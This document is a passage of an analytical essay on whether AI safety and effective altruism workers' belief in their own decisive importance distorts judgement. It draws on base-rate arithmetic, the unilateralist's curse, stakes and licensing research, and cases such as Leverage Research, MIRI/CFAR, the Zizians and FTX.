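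Yudkowsky thinks the same goes for people who work on existential risk. Suppose 10,000 people make a major contribution to the project that saves the world. Being one of them is unlikely, but far more likely than being an early human, and a person can see that she is donating or doing the research. However, unlike Petrov, who could tell from his console what his post was, she can't tell whether her project is the one that will work.

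### If ten in ten thousand are right

A simpler calculation is closer to the situation of someone in AI safety. Suppose 10,000 people think that the outcome depends on them, and ten are right. Before any further evidence, each has a 0.1% chance of being right. Feeling certain, finding the arguments about AI convincing or lying awake at night doesn't raise that chance, because the 9,990 who are wrong do these things too.

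Now suppose that half of those who are right have won a place on a prestigious fellowship, compared with 5% of those who are wrong. The fellows then include five people who are right and about 500 who are wrong. A fellow's chance of being right has gone up tenfold, but it is still only about 1%.

Evidence about a person's position can be much more informative. If five of the ten hold a post with the power to block the release of a dangerous model, and only five of the other 9,990 do, then someone in such a post has an even chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the most useful evidence is something few of the mistaken people have.

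Yudkowsky distrusts this way of reasoning because people who class themselves as deluded, and then dismiss each new thought as more delusion, can never discover that they were right. This is a fair warning against using base rates to end a discussion. In the example, though, the base rate didn't stop anyone from finding out, since one fact about a job was enough to move someone from 0.1% to 50%.

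A community can also check its members' beliefs about their own importance by adding them up. If each of the 1,100 people in AI safety thinks there is a 10% chance that she alone will decide the outcome, then together they expect 110 people to decide it alone, when at most one can. If each instead thinks she has an equal share in a joint effort, all 1,100 can be right. More than one person can be indispensable if the work is like a chain in which every link must hold, but then each person's importance also depends on all the others doing their part and on no one being able to replace her.

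The EA Forum page compares work on existential risk to voting, which people do because the result matters a lot, even though one ballot is very unlikely to decide it. The personal claim implies only slightly more expected good than an equal share does. Suppose that each of the ten people who are right could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point on her own. Someone with a 0.1% chance of being one of them would save 80,000 lives in expectation, compared with about 73,000 for the engineer.

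So believing the personal claim adds almost nothing to her reasons for doing the work. It also requires her to estimate a very small probability about herself, which people do badly.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Coxon's critics soon offered explanations for his belief. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim preposterous and describes him as "huffing the fumes". On Hamiel's account, people who predict doom hear mostly from others who agree with them, and their audiences reward them for making more extreme claims. Hamiel adds that the public has seen too many films about killer robots, and that AI companies welcome the alarm because investors will pay for technology powerful enough to end the world.

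Even if all of this is true, AI could still kill everyone. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, a man who fears burglars because he reads too much crime fiction could still be at risk of burglary if he leaves his back door open.

A diagnosis does weaken the case for worry somewhat, but less than people usually assume. Suppose the technical arguments alone persuade you that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. You then learn that many AI researchers are worried, and treating this as evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 raises your estimate to about 14%. If somebody then convinces you that these researchers would be just as worried even with safe AI, their worry is no longer evidence, and your estimate should return to 5%. You have no reason to lower it to zero, because the diagnosis doesn't affect the technical arguments.

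The marketing explanation fits Coxon particularly badly. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is good evidence that he is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, would announce that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product, but it may explain why executives don't mind the publicity.

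The same kind of argument can be made against people who believe AI is safe. An engineer whose shares haven't vested has a strong motive to believe it, but her motive is no better an argument against her view than Coxon's social circle is against Coxon's.

One rationalist, in an essay suggesting that people consider calming down in 2028, asked readers to imagine that many very smart people carry trauma from before they could speak, and that it affects how they see AI. A critic found it implausible that childhood trauma would distort so many accomplished researchers' judgement about AI but not about subjects where anyone can check their answers. The writer replied that the essay was about how people under strong psychological influences find it harder to tell what is real, and can't know how far their estimates have drifted until they look. The writer added that it was never meant to show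 that AI risk is unreal.

In that modest form, the diagnosis is a good reason to recheck the arguments. But the arguments are about AI, so a person who examines her childhood instead still won't know whether they are sound. MacAskill's suspicion of bias is easier to use because he first gives a reason to think the claim improbable, then asks whether error is the more likely explanation.

Hamiel also argues that anyone who predicts AI will cause human extinction should have to explain how, and finds that the answers are usually vague. Researchers at the think tank RAND couldn't show, in any of their scenarios, that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, though they couldn't rule it out. Hamiel is right that failing to rule out extinction doesn't make it likely, but the chance could still be more than minuscule.

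People who expect a catastrophe often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. The analogy works if AI becomes that much more capable than people and also acts against them. The two sides disagree about whether that will happen, but their argument is now about AI rather than Coxon.

Failed predictions are also fair evidence. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement, which did not happen in that time. This is a reason to doubt insiders who confidently make short-term predictions, but it would be a stronger reason if someone had kept a list of all such predictions, including those that came true.

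## What the belief can do to judgement

A person's belief in her own importance might worsen her decisions even if the belief is true. Shah thinks this happens often, but Jeyapragasan thinks it mostly doesn't. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on people in EA or AI safety, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, experiments on students, villagers and internet volunteers, and what insiders have noticed about their colleagues.

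### When the most optimistic person decides

A group can make bad decisions even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose ten research teams have each discovered how to make AI models much more capable, and each must decide whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each team has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In general, if *n* people each independently have a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful step that any of them can take alone, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

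Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and modelled how it grows with the number of people. In their model, each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a person acting alone would approve the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person approves it is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. As more people join, the group's average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further from the truth.

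Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin did, importing a dozen or two and reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse. If ten people must all agree to a good step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, somebody will block it 65% of the time. One of Wei Dai's readers suggested a rule against doing anything that a notable group considers very harmful. That rule has the same problem, because with enough notable groups, one of them will object to almost anything.

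Bostrom and colleagues think that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The obvious way is to share information and talk, but people may not know who else faces the same decision, they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing the information is sometimes itself dangerous.

Someone who can't talk to the others can still correct her own estimate. Her choice only matters if nobody else acts, so she should consider what she could infer from their inaction. Suppose she and four others each judge correctly 75% of the time, and the step was as likely to be good as bad before anyone looked at it. If she thinks it is good and the other four have held back because they think it is bad, the chance that she is right is only one in 28.

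*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if all five reason like this, they will all hold back whatever they think, so she can learn nothing from their inaction. The mathematical solution is for each person who favours the step to take it only some of the time. With 15 people of the same accuracy, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each supporter should act about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody takes a harmful step then falls from 99% to 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2%.

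Few people would do this calculation, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many could. The post is more hopeful because firms bidding in US federal auctions seem to handle a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. But a person who wrongly publishes a paper on AI may never find out that it was a mistake, whereas a firm that overpays soon sees the loss in its accounts.

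People can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide what to do. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how one would go if they can't hold it. In 1974 American microbiologists paused some genetic engineering research until they had discussed its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. But a national law doesn't bind other countries, so the most optimistic country may end up deciding, and existing institutions can be biased. A vote among those able to act also leaves out people who chose not to put themselves in that position because they thought acting was a bad idea. This would matter a great deal in AI, where a vote among the leading companies would exclude everyone who had decided not to start one.

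Voting also helps less when people make the same mistakes. If all ten research groups learned about AI from the same forum and would all make the same error, the chance of harm is 10% with or without a vote. The curse may therefore affect a close community like AI safety less than the formula implies, but consulting its own members also protects it less.

The main objection to this is that many people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries did a lot of good, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that conformity and fear of punishment already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes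 better than the failures, and that the curse could be real even if it has partly made up for too much deference in the past.

One reader of the post more usefully pointed out that the model assumes everyone wants the same outcome. Many of the officials who kept Ellsberg's documents secret had taken part in what the documents revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. People in EA share aims much more closely, so a colleague's decision not to act is better evidence that acting would be wrong. Another reader advised people to think for themselves but act together with others.

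The curse can arise without anyone holding the stakes, scarcity or personal claim, but the scarcity claim can stop people from correcting for it. When nobody is working on a promising idea, others may have overlooked it, or they may have judged it dangerous. EA trains its members to look for neglected work, and heroic responsibility means treating other people's inaction as a failure, so both make the first explanation come to mind more easily. A researcher could look for this effect in projects that one funder rejected as harmful and another later supported. She could check whether they turned out worse than projects nobody had rejected, and whether their founders had asked why the first funder said no.

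### Long shots and very large prizes

Suppose a founder thinks her project has a 1% chance of saving all eight billion people alive, when the real chance is 0.0001%. By her estimate, the project saves 80 million lives in expectation, but the correct figure is 8,000, so she has overestimated its value by a factor of 10,000.

Eight thousand lives is still a lot, so the project might be worth doing. The mistake matters when she compares the project with other options. If she leaves a job like the engineer's, which saves 73,000 lives in expectation, she thinks she is increasing her impact about a thousandfold, but she is giving up almost nine-tenths of it. If success would save only a hundred lives, she would turn the project down at either probability, and her mistake would do no harm.

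Mistakes about tiny probabilities also tend to be overestimates. If the true chance is one in a million, an estimate can be too low by at most one in a million, but too high by almost any amount. Choosing the project that looks best also favours overestimates, for the same reason that winning bidders at auctions pay too much. For example, suppose the founder compares ten equally good projects, and her estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Her favourite will look about 35 times better than it is, or about 300 times better if she compares a hundred projects. To correct for this, she should discount her estimates, especially the least certain ones.

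She could also be wrong about whether the project helps at all. *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, quotes Karnofsky, who considers AI safety a great cause but thinks the odds that his work does good rather than harm are probably "worse than 51/49". The post argues that people who push very hard towards a goal tend to bend the evidence to justify it, and have less time to question what they are doing.

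Small losses of judgement matter a lot if Karnofsky is right. At odds of 51 to 49, with benefits and harms of the same size, the expected gain is only 2% of the size of the effect. Suppose someone doubles her effect by working much harder, but becomes slightly worse at telling useful projects from harmful ones. If her odds fall to 50 to 50, her expected gain is zero. The post contains no data showing that hard work distorts judgement this much, or at all. One reader pointed out that questioning your plans can itself be hard work, so the real danger is rushing in a direction you have already chosen.

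The stakes claim makes the prize in these calculations enormous, and the personal claim makes a 1% chance of winning it easier to believe. A researcher could test whether this happens in AI safety by collecting founders' forecasts and asking experienced outsiders to forecast the same projects. Founders in any field usually overestimate their chances, so the test would need to show whether those who think the outcome depends on them overestimate by more.

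### Performing under pressure

People who feel that everything depends on them may also do their work less well. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues reported in *Large stakes and big mistakes* (2009) that very high rewards often made people perform worse, with some important exceptions.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ariely and colleagues describe asking 87 people from a rural town in India to play six games, including repeating a sequence of lights, steering a ball through a maze and fitting metal pieces into a frame. They randomly assigned each person a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The largest prize was nearly as much as an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players reached the top level in 26% of games for the smallest prize, 22% for the middle one and 6% for the largest. A quarter of those playing for 4 rupees reached the top level in the frame puzzle, but nobody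 playing for 400 rupees did.

The researchers then tested 24 students at MIT with top rewards of $30 and $300. The larger reward made the students worse at finding two numbers in a grid that added up to ten, but better at pressing two keys in turn as often as possible. An audience also made students worse at a thinking task. In Chicago, 39 students solved an average of 1.16 of three anagrams in private and 0.67 when others were watching.

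These were small experiments, and only three of the six games in India showed a clear difference when analysed separately. Researchers have retested the result much less than they have moral licensing, which comes up below. The games also lasted only a few minutes, whereas a researcher who spends five years on a problem has time to calm down and ask colleagues to check her work. The results seem more relevant to job interviews, or to deciding in an afternoon whether a model is safe to release.

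Large stakes alone don't create this kind of pressure. The players in India won or lost according to their own performance, so their situation is closer to the personal claim than to the stakes claim. The engineer who goes home at six thinks humanity may be in danger, but doesn't think its survival depends on how well she works this afternoon. An AI company could test for this pressure by planting known faults in its routine safety checks and the checks that decide whether it releases a model. If its staff missed more faults in the release checks, and especially if those who felt personally responsible missed the most, that would suggest that pressure was hurting their work.

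### Do good deeds excuse bad ones?

A common explanation for misconduct by idealists is that they feel they have earned it, which psychologists call moral licensing. In the best-known experiments, published by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, participants who had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements then showed more bias when choosing someone for an imaginary job.

The original effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who had rejected the statements would show more bias than a random person from the other group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that when many laboratories repeated the experiment together, the effect was only 0.15, which reduces the 73% to 54%. *Licensing via Credentials*,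 a later replication with 932 participants, found no consistent effect.

The wider evidence for moral licensing also looks weaker than it once did. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated an average effect of 0.31, but found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for publication bias with two methods, which gave estimates of 0.18 and roughly zero.

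Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, randomly selected studies that they could repeat online and reran them with samples two and a half times as large. Most of the original studies had found licensing. Of the 25 results the team tried to reproduce, only two showed licensing, one of them marginally. Five showed the opposite, with people who had done something good then behaving better, and 18 showed no clear effect.

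Part of the theory may still hold if the effect depends on being watched. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when somebody was openly watching, and zero when nobody was. People may feel able to relax a little once they have shown others that they are good, which wouldn't happen in an anonymous online study. But only 11 results, from 546 people, came from participants who knew they were being watched, and the plausible range for the effect in that group includes zero.

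So there is little reason to assume that someone who gave up a banker's salary will feel entitled to cheat on her expenses. If reputation drives licensing, EA is a reasonable place to look for it, since colleagues often know who took a pay cut and who gives away half their income. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) suggests that licensing also depends on how people think about what they have done. Those who connect a good deed with their values tend to keep behaving well, whereas those who think concretely about what they have achieved are more likely to behave badly afterwards. EA encourages both ways of thinking, because it asks members to care about everyone equally and to count the lives they have saved.

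The weak evidence for licensing doesn't show that heroic responsibility is safe, since these experiments didn't test people who break a rule because they think it is right. Someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on breaking a rule reasons from the stakes claim, and usually the personal claim as well, rather than from the thought "I have done so much already".

One experiment could test both. EA members would privately roll dice and report their score, with higher scores winning more money. Some would first read a reminder of how much they had donated, and would keep their winnings. Others would first read about the danger from AI, and their winnings would go to an AI safety charity. Two comparison groups would read nothing, and one would keep its winnings while the other's went to the charity. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had cheated, but far more sixes than expected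 by chance would show that some people in a group had.

### Power and self-image

Psychologists have also proposed that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. They often study this by asking students to recall having power over someone. The personal claim is also a belief in one's own power, but a person can hold it without feeling powerful around other people. A 24-year-old on a three-month contract may think that the future depends on her and still feel powerless in meetings. If the effect exists in AI safety, it is more likely to affect funders and managers, who have power over other people. A researcher could ask grantmakers to predict how rejected applicants would describe the decision, then compare the predictions with what the applicants wrote.

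Communal narcissists have a related problem, because they rate themselves as more helpful than their peers rate them. Peer ratings measure reputation rather than how much someone has helped. But if the same gap exists in AI safety, a researcher might keep working on a tool that nobody needs because she is sure everyone relies on it. Her organisation could ask her how many people used it last month and compare her answer with the usage logs.

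### Acting as if it were an emergency

People who think AI is an emergency sometimes put parts of their normal lives on hold. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) accepts that AI may kill everyone, but argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well a person knows what to do.

Skipping sleep can help someone finish a job in the next five hours, but it will make her less productive over a year. A homeowner about to lose her house can sensibly work long hours at a dull job, because she knows that paying the mortgage will solve the problem. Salamon thinks that nobody has such a reliable plan for AI. If so, broad knowledge, friendships and the ability to notice new things may be more useful than whatever people give them up for. Salamon wrote this when she thought the period of greatest danger could be two years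 away or more than thirty. But her argument depends more on the lack of a good plan than on having plenty of time, so it doesn't fail if AI arrives soon.

She also distinguishes emergencies that exhaust people from those that wake them up. After a brush with death, some people drop pointless obligations, repair friendships and start trying things they had put off. Others in an emergency live on stimulants in unpleasant houses and say they have no time for exercise or textbooks. One sign of the difference is whether people's long-term abilities are improving or getting worse.

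Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed, though he said he was very unsure. He suspected that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying to work 60 hours a week, even if she burns out and leaves the field permanently, especially if many others will join it later.

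Working 60 hours a week for two years comes to about 6,000 hours. Someone working 35 hours a week would take almost three and a half years to do as much, and every week after that would put her further ahead. So the gamble makes sense if the early work is much more valuable, if time is very short, or if nobody would hire her for 35 hours. Salamon replied that the field needs people who notice when their work has stopped making sense, and she expects to find more of them among people who work 35 hours. Salamon had made a similar bet herself. In 2009 she decided it was fine to cut corners because she only needed to work hard for five or perhaps ten years, after which the field would be so large that she would hardly matter. Thirteen years later, she still thought she made up a noticeable part of the field.

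Managers can also use the emergency to justify burdens on other people. Some people in the field have heard colleagues argue that AI is too urgent for managers to spend time improving poor working conditions. This argument often fails even if AI is that urgent. Suppose a manager needs two days to sort out a confusing process that wastes half a day a month for each of her ten staff. Fixing it would save five working days a month, so the team would recover her two days in less than two weeks. Delaying the fix would make sense only if the emergency ended before then.

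Salamon also suspects that people exaggerate emergencies because urgent messages spread well. A message that tells readers to drop everything and pass it on will reach more people than one that advises them to think about it next week, and people in a hurry are worse at spotting bad arguments. This is a reason to check a warning slowly before giving up sleep for it, though it doesn't show that any particular warning is false. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a personal essay by someone who moved into AI safety, describes how easy it is to become increasingly frightened when you think about AI's abilities every day. It argues that a 5% chance of catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to pause AI, and that higher estimates usually don't change what anyone should do. If so, exaggerating the danger makes people much more afraid while telling them hardly anything useful.

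The stakes claim is enough to start this kind of thinking if the danger also seems close. The scarcity claim makes it worse, because every hour a manager spends on training or appraisals seems to come out of a very small supply. An outsider could use organisations' records to check whether teams that describe their work as an emergency postpone more training and lose more staff than similar teams with the same funding.

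### What strong commitment adds

Some of the same research gives defenders of heroic responsibility reasons for hope. The MIT students pressed keys faster for the larger reward, and much AI safety work is similarly routine, such as rerunning tests or chasing people who haven't replied. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results and found that people who agreed to a small charitable request became more likely to agree to a bigger one, by 0.44 standard deviations. They found reliable evidence of licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, and the effect there was smaller, at 0.25. So a modest commitment may be more likely to lead to a bigger one than to be used as an excuse.

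Rob Bensinger, who also commented on Salamon's essay, thought many people needed to hear something closer to the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do much harder things without breaking down. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do, but added that they are often the same people who burn themselves out.

Commitment could also make people more likely to look for work that falls outside everyone's role. Nobody seems to have measured how often people in AI safety do this, or how often those who look find a real gap.

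Persistence can make a person much more likely to solve a research problem. Suppose a sound approach has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. A person who gives up after ten attempts has a 40% chance of solving the problem, while one who makes up to forty has an 87% chance. Someone who believes that nobody else will solve it may be the only one willing to keep trying after ten failures.

But she doesn't know whether the approach is sound. If she first gave it an even chance of being hopeless, ten failures should reduce her confidence in it to 37%, and forty to 11%. Her belief that nobody else will solve the problem gives her a reason to keep going, but it also makes those numbers harder to accept. A researcher could ask people at the start of their projects to write down how many failures would make them stop, and later check whether those who thought the outcome depended on them kept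 to that number.

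## Cases in which the belief is blamed for harm

People who think a sense of special importance does harm tend to cite the same five cases: a research group in California, a run of psychological crises around two Berkeley nonprofits, a small circle linked to six deaths, a multibillion-dollar fraud, and the companies that build the most advanced AI. Outsiders know about the first two mostly from former members' recollections. Only the fraud has gone through both a criminal trial and an appeal.

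### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. Its staff organised some of the earliest EA conferences but spent most of their time on psychology. At its largest the group had about 40 people, many of whom lived and worked together in the Bay Area. Anders broke up the original group in 2019, and a much smaller organisation kept the name.

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a member in the group's last years, published the essay *My Experience with Leverage Research*. She described a practice called debugging, in which one member questioned another to find the beliefs and fears holding that person back. The questioner might also have power over the other person's job. Some members came to think that rival teams were planting harmful influences, which they called demons, in their minds. Curzi recalled group sessions in which members spent several hours trying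 to get rid of one. She had trauma-like symptoms for a long time after she left.

Leverage was open about its ambitions. An early version of its plan was a huge flow chart that started with a theory of psychology and ended with a much better world. According to Curzi, the plan relied on young, mouldable people turning themselves into the equivalent of Elon Musk. Members who weren't yet exceptional had to become so, which is more demanding than simply believing they were special. Each flaw they found through debugging was then another obstacle to saving the world.

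The way the group lived and worked could explain much of the harm without the belief. Members practised something close to therapy on each other with no outside supervision, and the person asking a member about their childhood could be their manager, their housemate or both. That arrangement would probably cause harm at an ordinary company too. The mission may have mattered mainly because it gave people a reason to put up with the arrangement, and social dependence made it hard to leave.

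Anders responded with a public letter expressing regret for what Curzi had been through. Leverage later commissioned an inquiry, which reported that a few members had had very bad experiences, while most looked back on their time there more favourably. The inquiry deserves some suspicion because Leverage commissioned it. When the group broke up, it had also asked members to sign an agreement about what they would disclose, so other people's silence is hard to interpret. But the finding is consistent with Curzi's account. If it is roughly right, people who shared the same mission in the same buildings had very different experiences, so the mission alone can't have been enough to cause the harm.

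### The crises around MIRI and CFAR

A few days after Curzi's essay, Jessica Taylor published one about her own experiences. She had been a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had spent time around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques at workshops and shared MIRI's offices. In 2017 she was hospitalised for a psychotic break, during which she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers. She wrote that at least three others in the same social circle had also needed psychiatric hospital care.

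Taylor described colleagues who thought AI might end the world fairly soon and that very few people could do anything about it. She said researchers avoided telling even each other what they were working on, because MIRI feared that its ideas might help somebody build dangerous AI. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default, which supports her account of the secrecy. She also recalled that a CFAR instructor said yes when she asked whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk.

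Taylor's delusion looks like a reversal of the personal claim, because she still believed the fate of the world depended on her but thought she had already ruined it. This doesn't show that the belief caused her illness, since people who become psychotic usually draw the content of their delusions from their surroundings. A devout person may think he is the Messiah, and someone who watches a lot of spy films may think the secret service is after him, even if neither the church nor the films made him ill. Taylor's surroundings may likewise have shaped what she feared during the crisis without causing it.

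Hundreds of comments followed. One commenter saw the same pattern at Leverage, at MIRI and on the blog of the woman at the centre of the next case. In this pattern, a small group decides that the whole future depends on its work and that, for some reason, only its members can do it. The group then becomes secretive and falls out with the people closest to it. Since it has cut itself off from nearly everyone who could have helped, it tries to compensate by improving its members, who must overcome their inner obstacles until they are capable of historic breakthroughs. The commenter doubted that any of this made them more productive. Some of the commenter's fellow graduate students had done research easily, without inner turmoil, and got far more done than the commenter did with self-cultivation.

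The claim that only a few people can work on AI safety might do more damage in a closed group than in a large field. If AI safety is a hard technical problem like others, it should benefit from thousands of researchers trying different things, and it would be terrible news if only a dozen people could work on it. One reader was surprised by how readily rationalists accepted the claim on little evidence.

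Others thought the pattern fitted badly. Someone who had worked at CFAR for years wrote that these dynamics were mostly absent there, and that CFAR had made little progress on research because it had no full-time researchers and its staff were busy running workshops. Another reader thought most of the list would apply to any new and risky venture, since committed people start such ventures, small groups develop odd habits, and the warning signs look obvious afterwards.

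The psychiatrist Scott Alexander blamed a different circle in which Taylor had moved. He believed its members encouraged people to throw off ordinary social conditioning, sometimes with drugs. Taylor and the man Alexander considered the centre of the circle both disputed his account. After speaking to this man, Alexander added that the two men agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses in one part of the community around 2017, but still disagreed about its cause.

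Whether the four hospital cases were a cluster depends on how many people you count. This estimate treats all four as psychosis and assumes that one young adult in 2,000 develops it each year, which is roughly the right scale. In a community of 1,000 people, we should expect two cases in four years, and four or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. In a circle of 100 people, we should expect 0.2 cases, and the chance of four or more would be about one in 18,000. Taylor and her readers drew the boundary of the circle after they knew who had fallen ill, which makes it tempting to count a smaller group and makes the coincidence look more striking than it is.

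Taylor's essay is good evidence of what working at MIRI was like for her, and together with MIRI's own announcement it shows that the organisation was unusually secretive. But it is poor evidence about why several people became ill. Drugs, lack of sleep, family history and the age at which psychosis usually begins could each have contributed, and so could the belief, in any combination.

### The Zizians

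Journalists and police use the name "Zizians" for a small group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the Bay Area in about 2016 hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. LaSota rejects both the name and the description of the group as a cult. She attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and later fell out with the organisation. In 2019 she was one of four people arrested during a protest at a CFAR gathering.

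WTOP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) lists the six deaths that investigators have linked to the group. In 2022 a member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, died in a shooting at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 somebody killed the landlord, and a shootout on a Vermont motorway left a Border Patrol agent and another member dead. The prosecutions are spread across the country:

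- **Vermont.** Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty for the killing of the agent, David Maland. Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reported that the defence was questioning how accurate and forthright the officers' accounts were. In September a judge held the first hearing in more than a year and set another for 23 November, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.
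- **Pennsylvania.** In June 2026 prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents. As Ramer, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported, they don't believe she acted alone.
- **Maryland, federal court.** Prosecutors accuse LaSota of being an armed fugitive. The Banner reported her plea of not guilty. In March 2026 a judge ordered an evaluation of whether she was mentally fit to stand trial, which Associated Press covered, and by 12 November she was preparing to represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.
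- **Maryland, state court.** LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank face drug, gun and trespassing charges. The court put off their trial from early 2026 until June, as described in WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.
- **California.** Prosecutors have charged other associates over the attack on the landlord and his later killing. One murder case there had run into trouble by January 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026).

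The Vermont case and LaSota's federal case were both still awaiting trial in the autumn of 2026, so most claims about who killed whom, and why, are allegations.

LaSota's blog provides more evidence of her beliefs. She thought AI might destroy the world, considered eating animals a monstrous crime and regarded very few people as truly good. She also agonised over whether her own life would make humanity's survival more or less likely. The reader who described the pattern in closed groups thought her blog was the clearest example of it, because it was full of feuds and moral purity and she rarely asked how she knew she was right. The blog is much weaker evidence of what its readers believed, or of what anyone was thinking when shots were fired.

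The victims were also a landlord in a dispute with his tenants, a retired couple and a border agent, none of whom had anything to do with building AI. Someone who killed to prevent an AI catastrophe would presumably choose a target connected to it. These deaths look more like the result of quarrels over housing and family, and of a traffic stop, involving armed people who had cut themselves off from almost everyone. In court, LaSota has spoken of persecution and called the government's case against her part of a "genocide" against transgender people.

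The belief may still have had an indirect effect. To someone who thinks they are one of a few good people and that the world's fate depends on their actions, an eviction can feel like a threat to the world, and compromise like a betrayal. A grievance could plausibly escalate this way. But people with no views on AI have held off landlords and the police with guns many times, and believing that the authorities were evil was usually enough to motivate them.

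The case shows that a person can take the community's ideas to terrible extremes, but it is little evidence of how those ideas affect most people. Thousands of people read the same forums and worried about the same danger, and other rationalists published warnings about this group before the killings of January 2025.

### FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried

The facts are clearest in the case of FTX, because a jury heard the evidence and judges have reviewed the trial. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, which was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. He told customers their money was safe while moving billions of dollars of it to Alameda, a trading firm he also controlled. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers were short about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. The jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years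 in prison in 2024.

Sam Bankman-Fried lost the appeal against his fraud conviction on 12 June 2026. The court found that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). It also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*). A judge refused his request for a new trial, and he applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

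Bankman-Fried had said for years that he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away, an idea he took from MacAskill as a student. In conversation, he was also unusually willing to gamble with other people's futures. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing, and Bankman-Fried was inclined to. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so a person who cares only about the expected total should never stop. After ten rounds, the expected total has risen by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

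Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into his moral framework, and that he had put his chance of becoming US president at 5%. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to help the prosecution, but no obvious reason to invent such odd details. However, soon after FTX's collapse, Bankman-Fried told a journalist at Vox that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He may have been honest with the journalist, in his earlier statements about ethics, or in neither case.

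If Bankman-Fried's ethics were a front, the FTX case is evidence of how appearing altruistic can improve a reputation, not of what a sincere sense of mission does to people. If he was sincere, he looks more like someone who calculated that a very large benefit outweighed the rules. How he spent the money doesn't settle whether he was sincere. Luxury property in the Bahamas is hard to defend as a way to save the world, but he could have defended the political contributions and some of the investments that way, including a stake of about $500 million in Anthropic.

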